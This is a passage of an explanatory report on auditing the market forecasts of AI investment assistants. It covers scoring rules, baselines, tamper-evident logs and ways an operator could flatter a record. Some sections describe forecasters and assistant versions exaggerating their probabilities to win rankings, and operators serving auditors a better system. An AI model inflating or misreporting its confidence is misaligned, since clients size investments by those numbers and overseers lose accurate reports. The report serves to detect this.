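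The harsher penalty makes sense for a client who bets by the Kelly formula, though few clients do. At even odds, a Kelly bet multiplies the client's capital by 2p after a win and by 2(1 − p) after a loss, where p is the stated probability of winning. If a 90% forecast is wrong, the client keeps a fifth of the capital. A wrong 99% forecast leaves a fiftieth, and a wrong 100% forecast leaves nothing. The logarithmic score equals the logarithm of the capital multiplier, apart from an added constant.

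An infinite penalty can also obscure the rest of a forecaster's record. Dimitriadis and colleagues compare four sets of solar-flare forecasts. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better average Brier score than Trinity College Dublin, at 0.184 against 0.193. But its logarithmic score was infinite, against Trinity's 0.587, because it gave zero probability to something that happened. The economist Reinhard Selten objected to a rule that makes such an error "an unforgivable sin". An auditor who uses the logarithmic score can avoid the problem by barring forecasts of 0% and 100% in advance.

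Dimitriadis and colleagues also explain how the scores relate to decisions. Suppose a client will switch funds only if the probability of doing better exceeds 55%, because switching costs money. This client would switch at 57% or 99%, but not at 52%. Another client may have a threshold of 80%. The hit rate tests only the threshold of 50%. The Brier score averages the losses over all thresholds with equal weight, and the logarithmic score puts far more weight on thresholds near 0% and 100%. If one assistant does better than another at every threshold, it is better under any proper score and for any client.

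Usually neither assistant is better at every threshold. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scores can then rank two imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. The auditor must therefore choose the score before seeing any results. The Brier score is a sensible main score for an assistant with many ordinary clients, whose thresholds nobody knows. The logarithmic score is a useful addition where clients borrow to invest.

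### Scoring the interval

Counting how often outcomes fall inside the intervals isn't enough. An assistant could reach 80% by giving absurdly wide intervals four times out of five and absurdly narrow ones the rest of the time. The Winkler score, also called the interval score, measures width and misses together:

Winkler score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome falls outside

Here α is the share of outcomes that should fall outside the interval. For an 80% interval α is 0.2, so each point by which an outcome misses the interval adds 10 to the score. Lower scores are better. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the score to work by Dunsmore in 1968 and Winkler in 1972.

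The bank-fund interval runs from −9 to +12 percentage points, a width of 21. If fund A beats fund B by 0.6 points, the outcome lies inside the interval and the score is 21. If fund A trails fund B by 12 points, the outcome is 3 points below the interval and the score is 21 + 10 × 3, or 51. Suppose past returns alone would have given an interval from −12 to +14, which would score 26 in both cases. The assistant's narrower interval scores 5 better than that in the first case and 25 worse in the second.

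The factor of 10 makes the score proper. If the assistant lowers the bottom of its interval from −9 to −10, it adds 1 to the width every time and reduces the penalty by 10 whenever the outcome is below −10. This improves the average score only if that happens more than 10% of the time. The assistant therefore does best to set the bottom where the outcome has a 10% chance of being lower and, by the same reasoning, the top where it has a 10% chance of being higher.

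Gneiting and Raftery show why this is better than checking only coverage and width. They simulated a series whose volatility kept changing and made 100,000 forecasts with each of three kinds of 95% interval:

| Interval | Outcomes inside | Average width | Average Winkler score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows current volatility | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| Same range every time | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
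| Narrowest on average | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

All three intervals passed a coverage check, and the last was the narrowest. But that was because it shrank to a single point when volatility was highest, which is when a client most needs a warning. Its Winkler score was worse than that of the interval that widened with volatility.

An auditor can also split the Winkler score into width, penalties for outcomes below the interval, and penalties for outcomes above it. If most of the penalties are for outcomes below the interval, the assistant has been too optimistic. The score is in percentage points, so a few volatile shares can dominate an average that also includes bond funds. An auditor shouldn't add it to the Brier score, because any weighting of the two would be arbitrary. Ghosh and Devarakonda calculate a composite score for their FinBench test but treat the separate scores as the primary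 results.

### What the Brier score is made of

Two assistants can have the same Brier score for different reasons. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate calibration error and resolution, the auditor groups the conjectures by stated probability. Calibration error, which Murphy called reliability, is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its conjectures that came true. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share and the share of all conjectures that came true. Both averages weight each group by its number of conjectures. Uncertainty is the overall share that came true times one minus that share.

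This example reuses the 200 invented conjectures that illustrated expected calibration error. Of the 100 conjectures given a 60% probability, 58 came true, as did 33 of the 60 given 75% and 28 of the 40 given 90%. Overall, 119 came true, or 59.5%.

| Part | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.5 × 0.02² + 0.3 × 0.20² + 0.2 × 0.20² | 0.020 |
| Resolution | 0.5 × 0.015² + 0.3 × 0.045² + 0.2 × 0.105² | 0.003 |
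| Uncertainty | 0.595 × 0.405 | 0.241 |
| Brier score | 0.020 − 0.003 + 0.241 | 0.258 |

A forecaster who stated 59.5% every time would have scored 0.241, which equals the uncertainty. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) explains that a forecast is useful only if its resolution exceeds its calibration error, and this assistant's forecasts fail that test. Even perfectly correcting the stated probabilities would bring the score only to 0.238, barely better than the constant forecast, because the assistant hardly distinguishes likely conjectures from unlikely ones.

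The uncertainty term in the Brier score depends on the events, so a change in it can make a forecaster seem to improve. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* compares a Claude Opus model's forecasts on questions that resolved by the end of 2024 with its forecasts on questions that resolved from 30 June 2025. The Brier score improved from 0.207 to 0.193 because calibration error fell by 0.011 and uncertainty by 0.018. Resolution also fell, from 0.048 to 0.034, which means the model had become worse at telling events apart, and an auditor who looked only at the Brier score would have missed this.

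Resolution can also mislead, because it ignores whether forecasts point in the right direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes that a forecaster who states 100% for everything that doesn't happen and 0% for everything that does has the highest possible resolution. That forecaster also has the highest possible calibration error, so the auditor should always read the two measures together.

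The results also depend on how the auditor forms the groups. Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend a method that chooses the groups automatically, assuming only that events with higher stated probabilities happen at least as often as those with lower ones. The auditor then can't adjust the results afterwards by changing the groups.

### Baselines and skill scores

A Brier score of 0.236 says little without a comparison. A skill score supplies one:

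skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / baseline's Brier score)

The Brier skill score is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts as good as the baseline's, and negative for worse ones. It depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose an index rises in 62 of 100 periods, and an assistant gives a 70% chance of a rise every time. Its Brier score is 0.242. Its skill is +3% against a constant 50% forecast, which always scores 0.25, but −3% against a constant 62% forecast, which scores 0.236. The assistant's forecasts reflect only the fact that markets usually rise, and they overstate how often, but they look skilful against the 50% baseline.

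A model can do better than a coin flip but worse than the base rate. In the tests on later questions in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, did so with a score of 0.234, compared with 0.216 for the base rate (lower is better). Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, which was 0.024 to 0.033 better than the base rate. Measured against a coin flip, their advantage would be about twice as large or more. The models had only the questions, with no news, and only 14 of the later questions concerned finance.

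The auditor should take the base rate from earlier data, not from the conjectures under audit. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. If the baseline comes from the same outcomes, the skill score's denominator is small when most of those outcomes go the same way, so errors count for more. This gives a forecaster a reason to shade its probabilities, though the benefit of shading becomes negligible over many independent forecasts. Jolliffe and Stephenson note that the Brier skill score stays proper if the base rate comes from other data. The record for the bank-fund conjecture meets this condition because it fixes the base rate at 52% on the day of issue.

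An even simpler method is to report the average difference between the assistant's Brier score and the baseline's on the same conjectures. Comparisons between two assistants should also use the same conjectures, since otherwise one assistant may get easier ones.

Jolliffe and Stephenson also prove that, for a wide class of scores, no proper score can give every unskilled forecaster the same result. They therefore suggest that a forecaster should have to beat the best unskilled forecast available. For markets, an auditor could choose among these:

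| Baseline | Good for | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | Checking the calculation | Flatters anyone who expects a usual outcome |
| Historical base rate | Direction, and which of two funds does better | Slow to reflect changed conditions |
| Momentum rule | Short-term direction | Depends on the chosen period |
| Volatility model | Intervals and large falls | Says little about direction |
| Option-implied probability | Large moves in major indices | Includes a price for risk |

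FinBench's momentum baseline derives a probability from the last 30 minutes of returns. This takes almost no computation, so an assistant that can't beat the baseline hasn't shown any short-term insight.

A volatility model matters most for conjectures about losses. Suppose a bank fund has an expected return of 3% over six months and a volatility of 17% a year. If returns follow a normal distribution, the chance of a fall of more than 20% is about 3%. If volatility doubles to 34%, the chance rises to about 17%. A historical base rate would give the same probability in both conditions, so an assistant could beat it just by noticing that markets had become turbulent, but that would not be enough to beat a volatility model.

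#### What option prices include

Option prices offer a baseline that changes by the minute. A call option is the right to buy at a fixed price K on a future date. A trader can buy one call with a fixed price slightly below K and another slightly above it, and sell two at K. This package pays out only if the market ends close to K, so its cost shows what investors will pay for that outcome. Breeden and Litzenberger turned this into a formula, which *Historical Developments in Probability Measures for Asset Pricing* (2026) gives as:

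∂²C/∂K² = e^(−rT) f(K)

C is the price of the call, r the interest rate, T the time to the date, and f(K) the implied probability density at K. Adding up the density below a price gives the implied probability of ending below it.

Probabilities implied by market prices are called risk-neutral probabilities. They overstate the chance of a crash because investors pay extra for protection against one, knowing they will need the money more afterward. Suppose the true chance of a 20% fall is 3%, and investors value a euro after such a fall 1.8 times as much as a euro otherwise. The implied probability is then (0.03 × 1.8) / (0.03 × 1.8 + 0.97), or 5.3%. An assistant that repeated this number in 1,000 similar cases would predict 53 such falls, but only about 30 would happen.

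Actual option prices show this pattern. *Option-based Equity Risk Premiums* (2019) finds that the option-implied distribution puts more weight on falls than the paper's estimate of the real distribution does. Feldman, Heinecke and colleagues explain in *Market-Based Probabilities* that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis prefers option-implied probabilities for policymakers because they reflect how valuable resources will be in each future, as well as how likely it is. They are less suitable for an auditor who scores forecasts and wants only the likelihood.

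Adjusting market prices for a risk premium can change the forecast they imply. Quinn reports in *OIS, Fed Funds Futures Overstated Cut Chances* that market prices in late October 2019 implied that the US Federal Reserve would cut interest rates around the middle of 2020. When the Chicago Fed economist Stefania D'Amico removed an estimated risk premium of 2 to 3 hundredths of a percentage point per month, the prices implied no cut. The Federal Reserve did cut rates in March 2020, but because of the pandemic, so the cut doesn't show that the unadjusted forecast was better.

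The auditor should remove the premium from the baseline, because otherwise an assistant that states 3% can beat the unadjusted 5.3% without knowing anything about banks. *The Physical Crash Frontier* (2026) cites Martin and Shi's method for converting option-implied crash probabilities into real-world ones, and *Estimating real-world probabilities* (2020) reports better forecasts after correcting for investors' attitudes to risk and for sentiment. These methods need assumptions about investors, which the auditor should set in advance.

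For the two bank funds, the historical base rate is probably the best available baseline for direction. Option prices for a single index don't give the chance that one fund will beat another, because that also depends on how closely the funds move together.

### Scoring a recommendation

An auditor can judge a recommendation, which has no probability to score, by comparing its result with that of a default portfolio, which is what the client would otherwise have held. The record must name this portfolio on the day of the advice. If the auditor chooses it later, the same recommendation can look good or bad depending on whether they compare it with cash, bonds or shares.

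If a client has €200,000 in fund B and the assistant says that moving €20,000 into fund A would be reasonable, the default is to leave everything in fund B. The scorer should track both portfolios on paper, after fees, from the same starting prices to the same end date, whether or not the client follows the advice.

The default should also carry about as much risk as the recommendation. Suppose the default holds 60% shares and 40% cash, while the assistant recommends 90% shares and 10% cash. If cash earns nothing, the recommendation will beat the default by three percentage points when shares rise 10% and trail it by three when they fall 10%. Neither result shows whether the assistant's judgement was good, because both follow from holding more shares.

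Even with a fair default, one result proves very little about the quality of the advice. The assistant forecasts an expected gain of only €300 from moving the €20,000, with a standard deviation of about €1,640. An auditor who counted every failure to beat the default as bad advice would mark down 43% of such recommendations even if the forecast were exactly right.

A good result can be just as misleading. For the client with the €48,000 tax bill, the default should be cash. About 60% of the time, putting all the savings into the bank fund would beat cash that earns nothing, but it would also carry a 28% chance of missing the payment. An auditor who only compared returns would therefore usually approve this unsuitable advice.

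The auditor should check such a recommendation against a loss limit that the client agreed in advance, using the information the assistant had when it made the recommendation. The risk estimate can get a Brier score, because "There is a 28% chance that this portfolio will be worth less than €48,000 in June" is a conjecture like any other. The auditor can then check whether portfolios across many clients missed their goals as often as the assistant predicted, and report the average difference from the default separately.

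### When accuracy and profit diverge

Profit may seem the obvious test of a market forecast, but a less accurate forecaster can earn more. Suppose a contract pays €1 if an event happens and costs €0.50, so that the market in effect states 50%. The true probability is 60%. An example in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compares two forecasters, who state 45% and 90%:

| Forecaster | Expected Brier score | Trade | Expected profit per contract |
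|---|---|---|---|
| States 45% | 0.2625 | Bets against the event | −€0.10 |
| States 90% | 0.3300 | Bets on the event | +€0.10 |

The forecaster who states 45% is much closer to the truth but is below the market price, which is itself too low. The other forecaster's estimate is far too high, but buying at that price still makes money.

Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, worked out how the two measures relate. Suppose a forecaster states p, the market price is m, and the forecaster buys 2(p − m) contracts, or bets against the event if this is negative. Without trading costs:

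expected profit = market's expected Brier score − forecaster's expected Brier score + (p − m)²

For the forecaster who states 90%, this is 0.25 − 0.33 + 0.16, or €0.08. The forecaster is less accurate than the market, but the gain from disagreeing with it more than makes up for this. The formula shows that a forecaster who beats the market's Brier score can expect a profit from bets of this size. An expected profit isn't guaranteed with other bet sizes. In a three-outcome example from Gu and colleagues, the forecaster is more accurate than the market but loses 28% of the stake on average when betting by the Kelly formula.

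They then tested 94,453 forecasts by 18 AI models on Kalshi and Polymarket, simulating trades at past prices. One version of GPT-5.5 was slightly less accurate than the market but earned 16.8% on the money it spent. Its lower accuracy reduced its return by 15.4 percentage points, while its disagreement with the market added 32.2. The simulation assumed that the trades wouldn't move prices.

Profit can also depend on a few lucky trades. In a test with real money, Gu and colleagues gave a Gemini 3 agent $200 to trade on Kalshi, and it gained 80% in 26 days. Without its three best and three worst trades, the gain was 24%. An auditor can report such a return, but it shouldn't replace the Brier score. A client who reads "90%" will size an investment by that probability, which can be wrong even when the trade makes money.

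### Prizes for first place

A proper score stops rewarding honesty when only the forecaster with the best score wins a prize. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and a second believes it has a 90% chance. If both report what they believe, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. If the first reports 95% instead, they win whenever the event happens, which they think has an 80% chance. Exaggerating worsens their expected Brier score by 0.0225 but quadruples their chance of winning the prize.

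Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, to forecast college basketball results. He modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five. This was a sensible response to the prize, but it meant the organisers didn't get his best estimate of each game.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for choosing the winner can always make honesty strictly best. They propose a lottery in which a better score gives a better chance of winning. With two forecasters, each one's chance is 50% plus half the amount by which its Brier score beats the other's. In the example, the honest forecaster, who believes the probability is 80%, expects a 50.5% chance of winning. Stating 95% would lower that to 49.4%.

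A single lottery often gives the prize to the less accurate forecaster. Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose holding a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win. But this version guarantees honesty only if forecasters believe the events are independent. Conjectures about markets rarely are, since one crash can decide hundreds of them.

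Public rankings of investment assistants could create the same incentive to exaggerate as a prize, because the top place attracts customers. A developer could also select for exaggeration without intending to. If it tests ten versions of an assistant for one quarter and releases the one that ranks first, a version that gave 95% to a rising market will often beat one whose honest estimate was 65%. The developer could instead publish every version's average margin over the base rate and treat versions with similar margins as tied.

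## What must be logged, and who decides the outcomes?

Every score depends on a complete list of conjectures and a correct verdict on each. The firm that runs the assistant usually controls both and gains from a good score, so an auditor needs a log that the firm can't secretly change and verdicts that someone outside the firm can check.

### Capturing the conjecture

At 12:15 on 7 December 2026, the assistant tells the client that the bank fund has a 57% chance of doing better. The most reliable way to log this is for the assistant to fill in the structured record first. A program then checks that no field is empty and builds the client's message from the record. If the assistant wrote the message and the record separately, it might tell the client 60% and log 57%.

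The rest of the chat may contain other conjectures. If the client asks about interest rates, the assistant may add, "Banks usually gain from this, so I'd expect a good spring." The firm therefore needs a second program, usually another language model, to search the whole conversation for conjectures. An auditor of a chatbot that keeps no structured records would have to rely entirely on this program.

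Extraction needs two measures because the program can extract sentences that aren't conjectures and miss ones that are. Precision is the share of extracted sentences that are conjectures, and recall is the share of conjectures that the program extracts. Suppose some chats contain 400 conjectures, and the program extracts 450 sentences, of which 360 are conjectures. Its precision is 80% (360/450) and its recall is 90% (360/400).

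*Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?* (Kannan, Banafar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten models could extract forward-looking claims from 50 IPO filings, in which human annotators had marked 5,066 such claims. Gemma 4 31B found the largest share of these, 82.9%, but only 16.4% of what it extracted matched a marked claim, and no model reached 18% on that measure. An investment firm could probably do better, because chats are much shorter than these filings and the test included none of the strongest models, but it would still have to measure its own error rate.

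The models also missed some kinds of claim more than others. Claude Haiku 4.5 found 75% of the claims about market opportunities but only 40% of those about a company's organisation and culture. A similar imbalance would distort an assistant's score. If the extractor detects "bank shares will rise" more easily than "banks could struggle", the log will over-represent optimistic conjectures.

Results on short texts are better. *Decoding Market Emotions in Cryptocurrency Tweets via Predictive Statement Classification* (2026) compared GPT-4o's judgments of whether a tweet contained a prediction with human judgments. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.75. Since about 36% of the tweets contained predictions, GPT-4o and the human labels agreed on roughly 88% of tweets. But the labelling rules kept only the main prediction in each tweet, and an audit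 needs all of them.

People can't label everything, so they have to check a sample. For *VideoConviction* (Galarnyk, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2025), experts spent 457 hours finding and labelling share recommendations in 288 YouTube videos, or about 40 minutes per recommendation. The models tested often mistook general commentary for a definite recommendation.

The choice of sample determines which errors the checkers can find. In *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (2026), a model flagged sentences that cited prediction-market odds, and two people who couldn't see its labels checked 303 items. By the first checker's labels, 98.7% of the flagged citations were correct. Because the sample came from items the model had flagged, the checkers couldn't tell how many citations the model had missed. An assistant's checkers should therefore read randomly chosen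 conversations, including some in which the extractor found nothing.

Scorers also need the whole conversation. *VISTA* (2025), a study of fact-checking in dialogue, found that some claims could be verified only with the help of earlier turns. For example, without the client's question, a scorer can't tell what "it" refers to in "Yes, it should do better by June." In the same study, the sets of claims that two human annotators identified overlapped by only 75% on average.

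The extractor should process each conversation on the day it takes place. If a model assigns a date to "soon" in July, it may already have data from June and pick a date that makes the assistant look accurate. If a sentence has no time horizon, the extractor should log it as unscorable rather than supply one. The firm should publish the share of unscorable conjectures, since otherwise it could avoid bad scores by having the assistant speak vaguely.

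### What else the log needs

The record for the two bank funds describes the conjecture. An auditor also needs to know how the assistant produced it:

| Item | Use in an audit |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and settings, such as temperature | A provider can replace the model behind an unchanged product name |
| System instructions, the standing text a firm gives the model before the client's question | A change from "be cautious" to "be encouraging" can alter every forecast |
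| The client's prompt and the earlier conversation | They show what the assistant was answering |
| Retrieved news and prices, with publication times | They show whether the assistant could already have known the outcome |
| The model's raw probability and any correction | The auditor can test whether the correction helped |
| The message as the client saw it, with the time | The score must use the number the client read |

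Logging only the inputs is not enough, because the model might answer the same prompt with 52% the next day. The provider may also have withdrawn the model by the time the auditor wants to rerun it.

### Fixing the record in time

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing 57% to 52% in the file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The firm can therefore publish the hash in December without publishing the record. In June, an auditor calculates the record's hash again and compares it with the published one.

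If the rest of the record is easy to guess, an outsider could try every probability from 0% to 100% until one gave the published hash. To prevent this, the firm adds a long random number, called a salt, to the record before calculating the hash.

A hash doesn't prove when the record existed, so the firm could write the record in June and date it the previous December. To get a trusted timestamp, the firm sends the hash to an outside company, which adds the time from its own clock and signs the result. Anyone can check the signature, and the company never sees the record. The timestamp proves that the record existed by that time, but the firm could still timestamp ten contradictory records and throw nine away.

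An append-only Merkle log exposes such deletions. Suppose the firm makes four records in a day, with hashes h₁ to h₄. It joins the hashes in pairs (‖ means "joined to") and applies the hash function H again:

h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂)

h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)

root = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

The firm publishes the root every evening. If it later deletes or changes any of the four records, it can no longer reproduce that root. To prove that the third record is in the log, the firm supplies h₄ and h₁₂, from which the auditor can calculate the root. For a log with a million records, such a proof needs only about 20 hashes. When the log grows, another short proof shows that the new version contains the old one unchanged. Public logs of website security certificates work this way.

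The firm might show one log to the auditor and another to its clients, so it should publish the log's Merkle roots somewhere it doesn't control. The log also can't show that the firm left a record out. Receipts help with this: if every message comes with an entry number and a hash, any client can later demand proof that the entry is in the log. Few clients would ask, but the firm wouldn't know in advance which ones.

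### From the due date to a verdict

On 14 June 2027 a program collects the closing prices and dividend notices named in the record and saves copies. It calculates a return of 6.6% for the bank fund and 6.0% for the other, then adds the verdict "true" to the log as a new entry. An auditor can repeat the calculation from the saved copies.

The client and the firm then have a fixed period, perhaps ten working days, to object. Any dispute goes to an independent person, who should see the resolution condition and the data but not the stated probability, because it would show how much the firm stood to gain. The decision and its reasons go into the log as a new entry, and the first verdict stays there.

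Some conjectures, such as that a bank will cut its dividend, can't be scored from price data alone because they depend on news. Bosse and colleagues used three AI agents based on Gemini 3 Pro to research the outcomes of their 1,499 questions, and a fourth, based on Opus 4.5, for the 131 questions (8.7%) on which the three disagreed. An expert who checked 100 of the results found two wrong answers and two questions that the agents should have voided. The Gemini agents alone would have voided no questions, because they tended to accept search results without checking whether the question allowed that source.

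The agents also struggled to use databases that require filling in a form, and to confirm that obscure events hadn't happened. A search that finds no report of a small bank's dividend cut doesn't prove that there was no cut. Even when all the agents agree, they can be making the same error, especially if they are copies of one model. Two Gemini agents with the same instructions disagreed with each other on 70 questions, while each disagreed with a Gemini agent with different instructions on 100 to 102.

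Vague claims are much harder to judge. Kannan and colleagues had eight models decide whether 1,000 of the companies' claims had come true, choosing among five verdicts such as "delivered", "partially delivered" and "indeterminate". The models matched the human verdicts on between 18.1% and 44.1% of the claims. The humans marked 36.9% of the claims as delivered, while Gemma 4 31B marked 50.7% and GPT-6 Luna marked 20.8%. A firm could make its record look much better by choosing its judge after seeing such figures, so the log should name the judge in advance.

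Wrong verdicts also distort measured calibration. If 5% of verdicts are wrong at random, conjectures with a true probability of 90% will be marked true 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86% of the time, so a perfectly calibrated assistant would look overconfident.

Human checking is practical if the agents decide most of the outcomes. The expert in the study by Bosse and colleagues needed an average of 13 minutes per question, even with AI help. At that rate, checking 1,000 conjectures would take 217 hours. Checking only the 87 or so disputed ones and a random 100 of the others would take about 40 hours.

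### What firms must already keep

US brokers already have to preserve much of this material. SEC Rule 17a-4 (eCFR, *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*) requires a broker to keep the business communications it sends and receives for at least three years. If the broker keeps them electronically, the system must either record the time of every change and deletion or store the files in a form that nobody can rewrite or erase. The SEC says only the second method used to be allowed. Both methods protect the original text, but the broker runs the system, so an outsider can't verify the records as easily as with a published Merkle root.

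A three-year retention period is too short for some conjectures. If a broker's assistant makes a five-year forecast in December 2026, the broker may delete the conversation in December 2029, two years before anyone can score it. To make an audit possible, the retention period should begin when the conjecture resolves.

SEC Rule 204-2 (eCFR, *Books and records to be maintained by investment advisers*) requires investment advisers to keep written communications about any advice or recommendation for five years after the end of the financial year. An adviser that publishes the performance of its recommendations must also keep the papers needed to demonstrate the calculation, but this requirement doesn't apply to an adviser that never calculates performance.

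In the EU, MiFID II requires investment firms to keep records for five years, or up to seven if the regulator asks. Delegated Regulation 2017/565 requires any correction, and what the record contained before it, to be easy to see. For advice to retail clients, the firm must record when it gave the advice and which instrument it recommended, and keep the suitability report. A conjecture that leads to no recommendation or order may fall outside these requirements.

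FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) comes closest to describing a log for AI. It suggests that brokers using generative AI consider monitoring prompts and answers, for example by storing logs of both, tracking which model version they used and when, and regularly checking for errors or bias. It also warns that an AI agent's many steps can be hard to trace. According to the law firm Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), FINRA's monitoring advice is much more specific than it was a year earlier.

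These are suggestions. FINRA presents the report as information for firms, and its *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a separate post about AI agents, states that it creates no new legal requirements.

None of these rules requires a firm to check its assistant's conjectures against what happened. The rules do give an auditor records to check, because a regulated firm that logged only its successes would still have to keep the conversations containing its failures. Makers of general chatbots outside the regulatory perimeter don't have these duties.

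### How an operator can flatter the record

Fund management has a similar problem, because a manager with 50 client portfolios could advertise only the best one. CFA Institute's *Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS®) for Firms* (2019), a voluntary code from an association of investment professionals, prevents this by having firms group portfolios with similar strategies into "composites" and report each group's average return, weighted by portfolio size. Every fee-paying client portfolio for which the firm makes the investment decisions must belong to at least one composite.

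An assistant's operator could group conjectures in the same way. One group might contain all conjectures about which of two European share funds will return more over three to twelve months. The operator would define the group in advance, and every conjecture that fitted the definition would count.

#### Leaving conjectures out

An operator could log only the conjectures it expects to succeed, or wait a few weeks to see how each one is doing before logging it. Automatic logging and daily roots prevent this delay. To find omissions, the auditor can randomly sample conjectures from the stored conversations and check that each is in the log. If 5% are missing, a sample of 100 has a 99.4% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰).

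This works only if the auditor has all the conversations. If the firm rents its model from another company, that company's usage records give a count that the firm doesn't control.

#### Choosing easy questions

An assistant can earn a good score by making easy conjectures, such as "There is a 99% chance that this broad fund won't lose a third of its value next month." Suppose it makes 900 conjectures like this, of which 99% come true, and 100 difficult ones with an average Brier score of 0.26. Its overall score is 0.035, which looks very good, but it would have done better on the difficult conjectures by always saying 50%.

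Comparing each conjecture with its base rate removes the credit for easy questions. But easy questions still pull the average difference toward zero, so the operator should report each group of conjectures separately. The auditor can also have the assistant answer a standard list of questions every week. The auditor should ask them through ordinary client accounts, since an operator that recognised the auditor could answer with a better and more expensive system.

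#### Running many versions and publishing one

An operator could run 64 versions of an assistant, each with a different sequence of monthly "up" or "down" calls for the next six months. There are only 64 such sequences, so one version will be right every month without any skill. The operator could then publish that version's record and delete the others.

Publishing every version's results works only if the operator can't hide a version, so the operator should register each one, including test versions, in the log before that version makes its first conjecture. The CFA Institute's code forbids firms from linking actual performance to theoretical past performance. Under the same principle, a version that did well in tests on old data would start its live record from zero.

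#### Retiring a failed model

Suppose the first model does worse than the base rate by an average of 0.02 over 500 conjectures, and its replacement does better by an average of 0.01 over 100. An operator that shows only the current model reports an improvement of 0.01 over the base rate, although the service as a whole did worse than the base rate by an average of 0.015 over all 600 conjectures.

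Under the GIPS standards, a closed portfolio's results stay in the composite's history, and a closed composite stays on the firm's list for at least five years. An operator should likewise keep a retired model's results and continue to resolve its outstanding conjectures, some of which may not fall due for years.

When an operator replaces the assistant's model, the old model's good results shouldn't count as evidence for the new one. Under the GIPS standards, a firm that takes over another firm's business may link the old record to its own only if, among other conditions, substantially all the investment decision-makers move too and the decision process stays largely intact. Replacing the model changes the decision-maker, so the operator should report results for the whole service and for each version, with the date of every change.

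#### Rewording after the fact

Hashes prevent an operator from changing a conjecture's wording, but not from reinterpreting it. Suppose an assistant favoured the other fund, and the bank fund wins only because of its dividend. The operator might argue that the conjecture was about price alone. The verdict must follow the original record, under which dividends count.

An operator could also redefine a group of conjectures, for example by restricting it to large companies after the assistant's forecasts for small ones did badly. The GIPS standards forbid applying a new composite definition retroactively, and the same rule would work here. Earlier conjectures would stay in the group they belonged to when the assistant made them.

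The GIPS standards can't be applied directly to an assistant that only gives advice, because composites contain only assets that a firm manages. The standards also cover returns, not the accuracy of forecasts. But they show that an industry can agree on rules against selecting favourable results.

### Client privacy

An auditor needs the conversations to find missing conjectures, but they may contain a client's income, debts or illnesses. The firm should therefore keep the conjectures and hashes in the log, and store the conversations separately in encrypted form under a code for each client. US rules in the eCFR already let advisers use codes to identify clients to whom they provide investment supervisory services.

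Removing names isn't always enough to hide a client's identity. A relative or an accountant could recognize the client with the tax bill from "There is a 28% chance that this portfolio will be worth less than €48,000 in June." The operator should publish such conjectures only as part of group totals. The exact time of a question about a tiny company could also identify someone, so the public log might give only the date, while the auditor can see the exact time.

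An append-only log can conflict with a client's right under EU law to have personal data erased. If the log stores conversations only as salted hashes, the firm can delete the original conversation and the salt when its legal duty to keep them ends. The log remains intact, but nobody can practically recover the text from the hash. A regulator might still treat the hash as personal data while the firm holds the conversation. Scores and verdicts without personal details can stay in the log indefinitely.

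### Who should be the auditor?

The firm can audit its own assistant most cheaply because it has all the data, and it can find a problem within days. However, it also has the strongest reason to interpret doubtful cases in its own favour. An internal audit helps the firm improve the assistant but gives clients little reason to trust the published score.

A regulator has no stake in the score and can demand a regulated firm's records. Under Rule 17a-4, for example, a broker must be ready to provide its records immediately. But regulators mostly check whether firms follow the rules, and they would need more staff to score thousands of forecasts. Clients might also mistake a score published by a regulator for official approval of the assistant. A regulator is better suited to investigating suspected fraud than to resolving conjectures every week.

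An outside assessor can do this routine work, although it may be lenient with a firm that pays its fees. A fixed contract of several years that gives the assessor the right to publish the results, whatever they are, would reduce this risk. The assessor would choose the sample of conversations, appoint the person who settles disputes, and recalculate the scores.

The recalculation matters because an auditor can approve a firm's procedures without checking its numbers. Under the GIPS standards, a firm can choose to have an outside verifier check whether it has designed and applied suitable policies. The CFA Institute requires verified firms to state that verification gives no assurance "on the accuracy of any specific performance report". Firms can pay for a separate examination of a particular composite. A client choosing an investment assistant would need both its procedures and its numbers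 checked.

If the maker of a general chatbot won't cooperate, an assessor can put questions to the chatbot and log the answers. The assessor controls the wording, timing and choice of questions, and needs no private data. But the assessor learns only how the chatbot answers those questions, and real clients may phrase theirs differently, mention their hopes, or press for a more definite answer.

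## How many resolved conjectures does it take to tell skill from luck?

Even with a complete log and correct verdicts, an assistant can score well by luck or badly despite skill. Suppose half of all conjectures of some kind come true, and an assistant can pick ones that come true 55% of the time and states 55% for each. After 100 conjectures, there is still a 31% chance that its Brier score is worse than that of someone who always says 50%.

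### A small edge takes thousands of conjectures to prove

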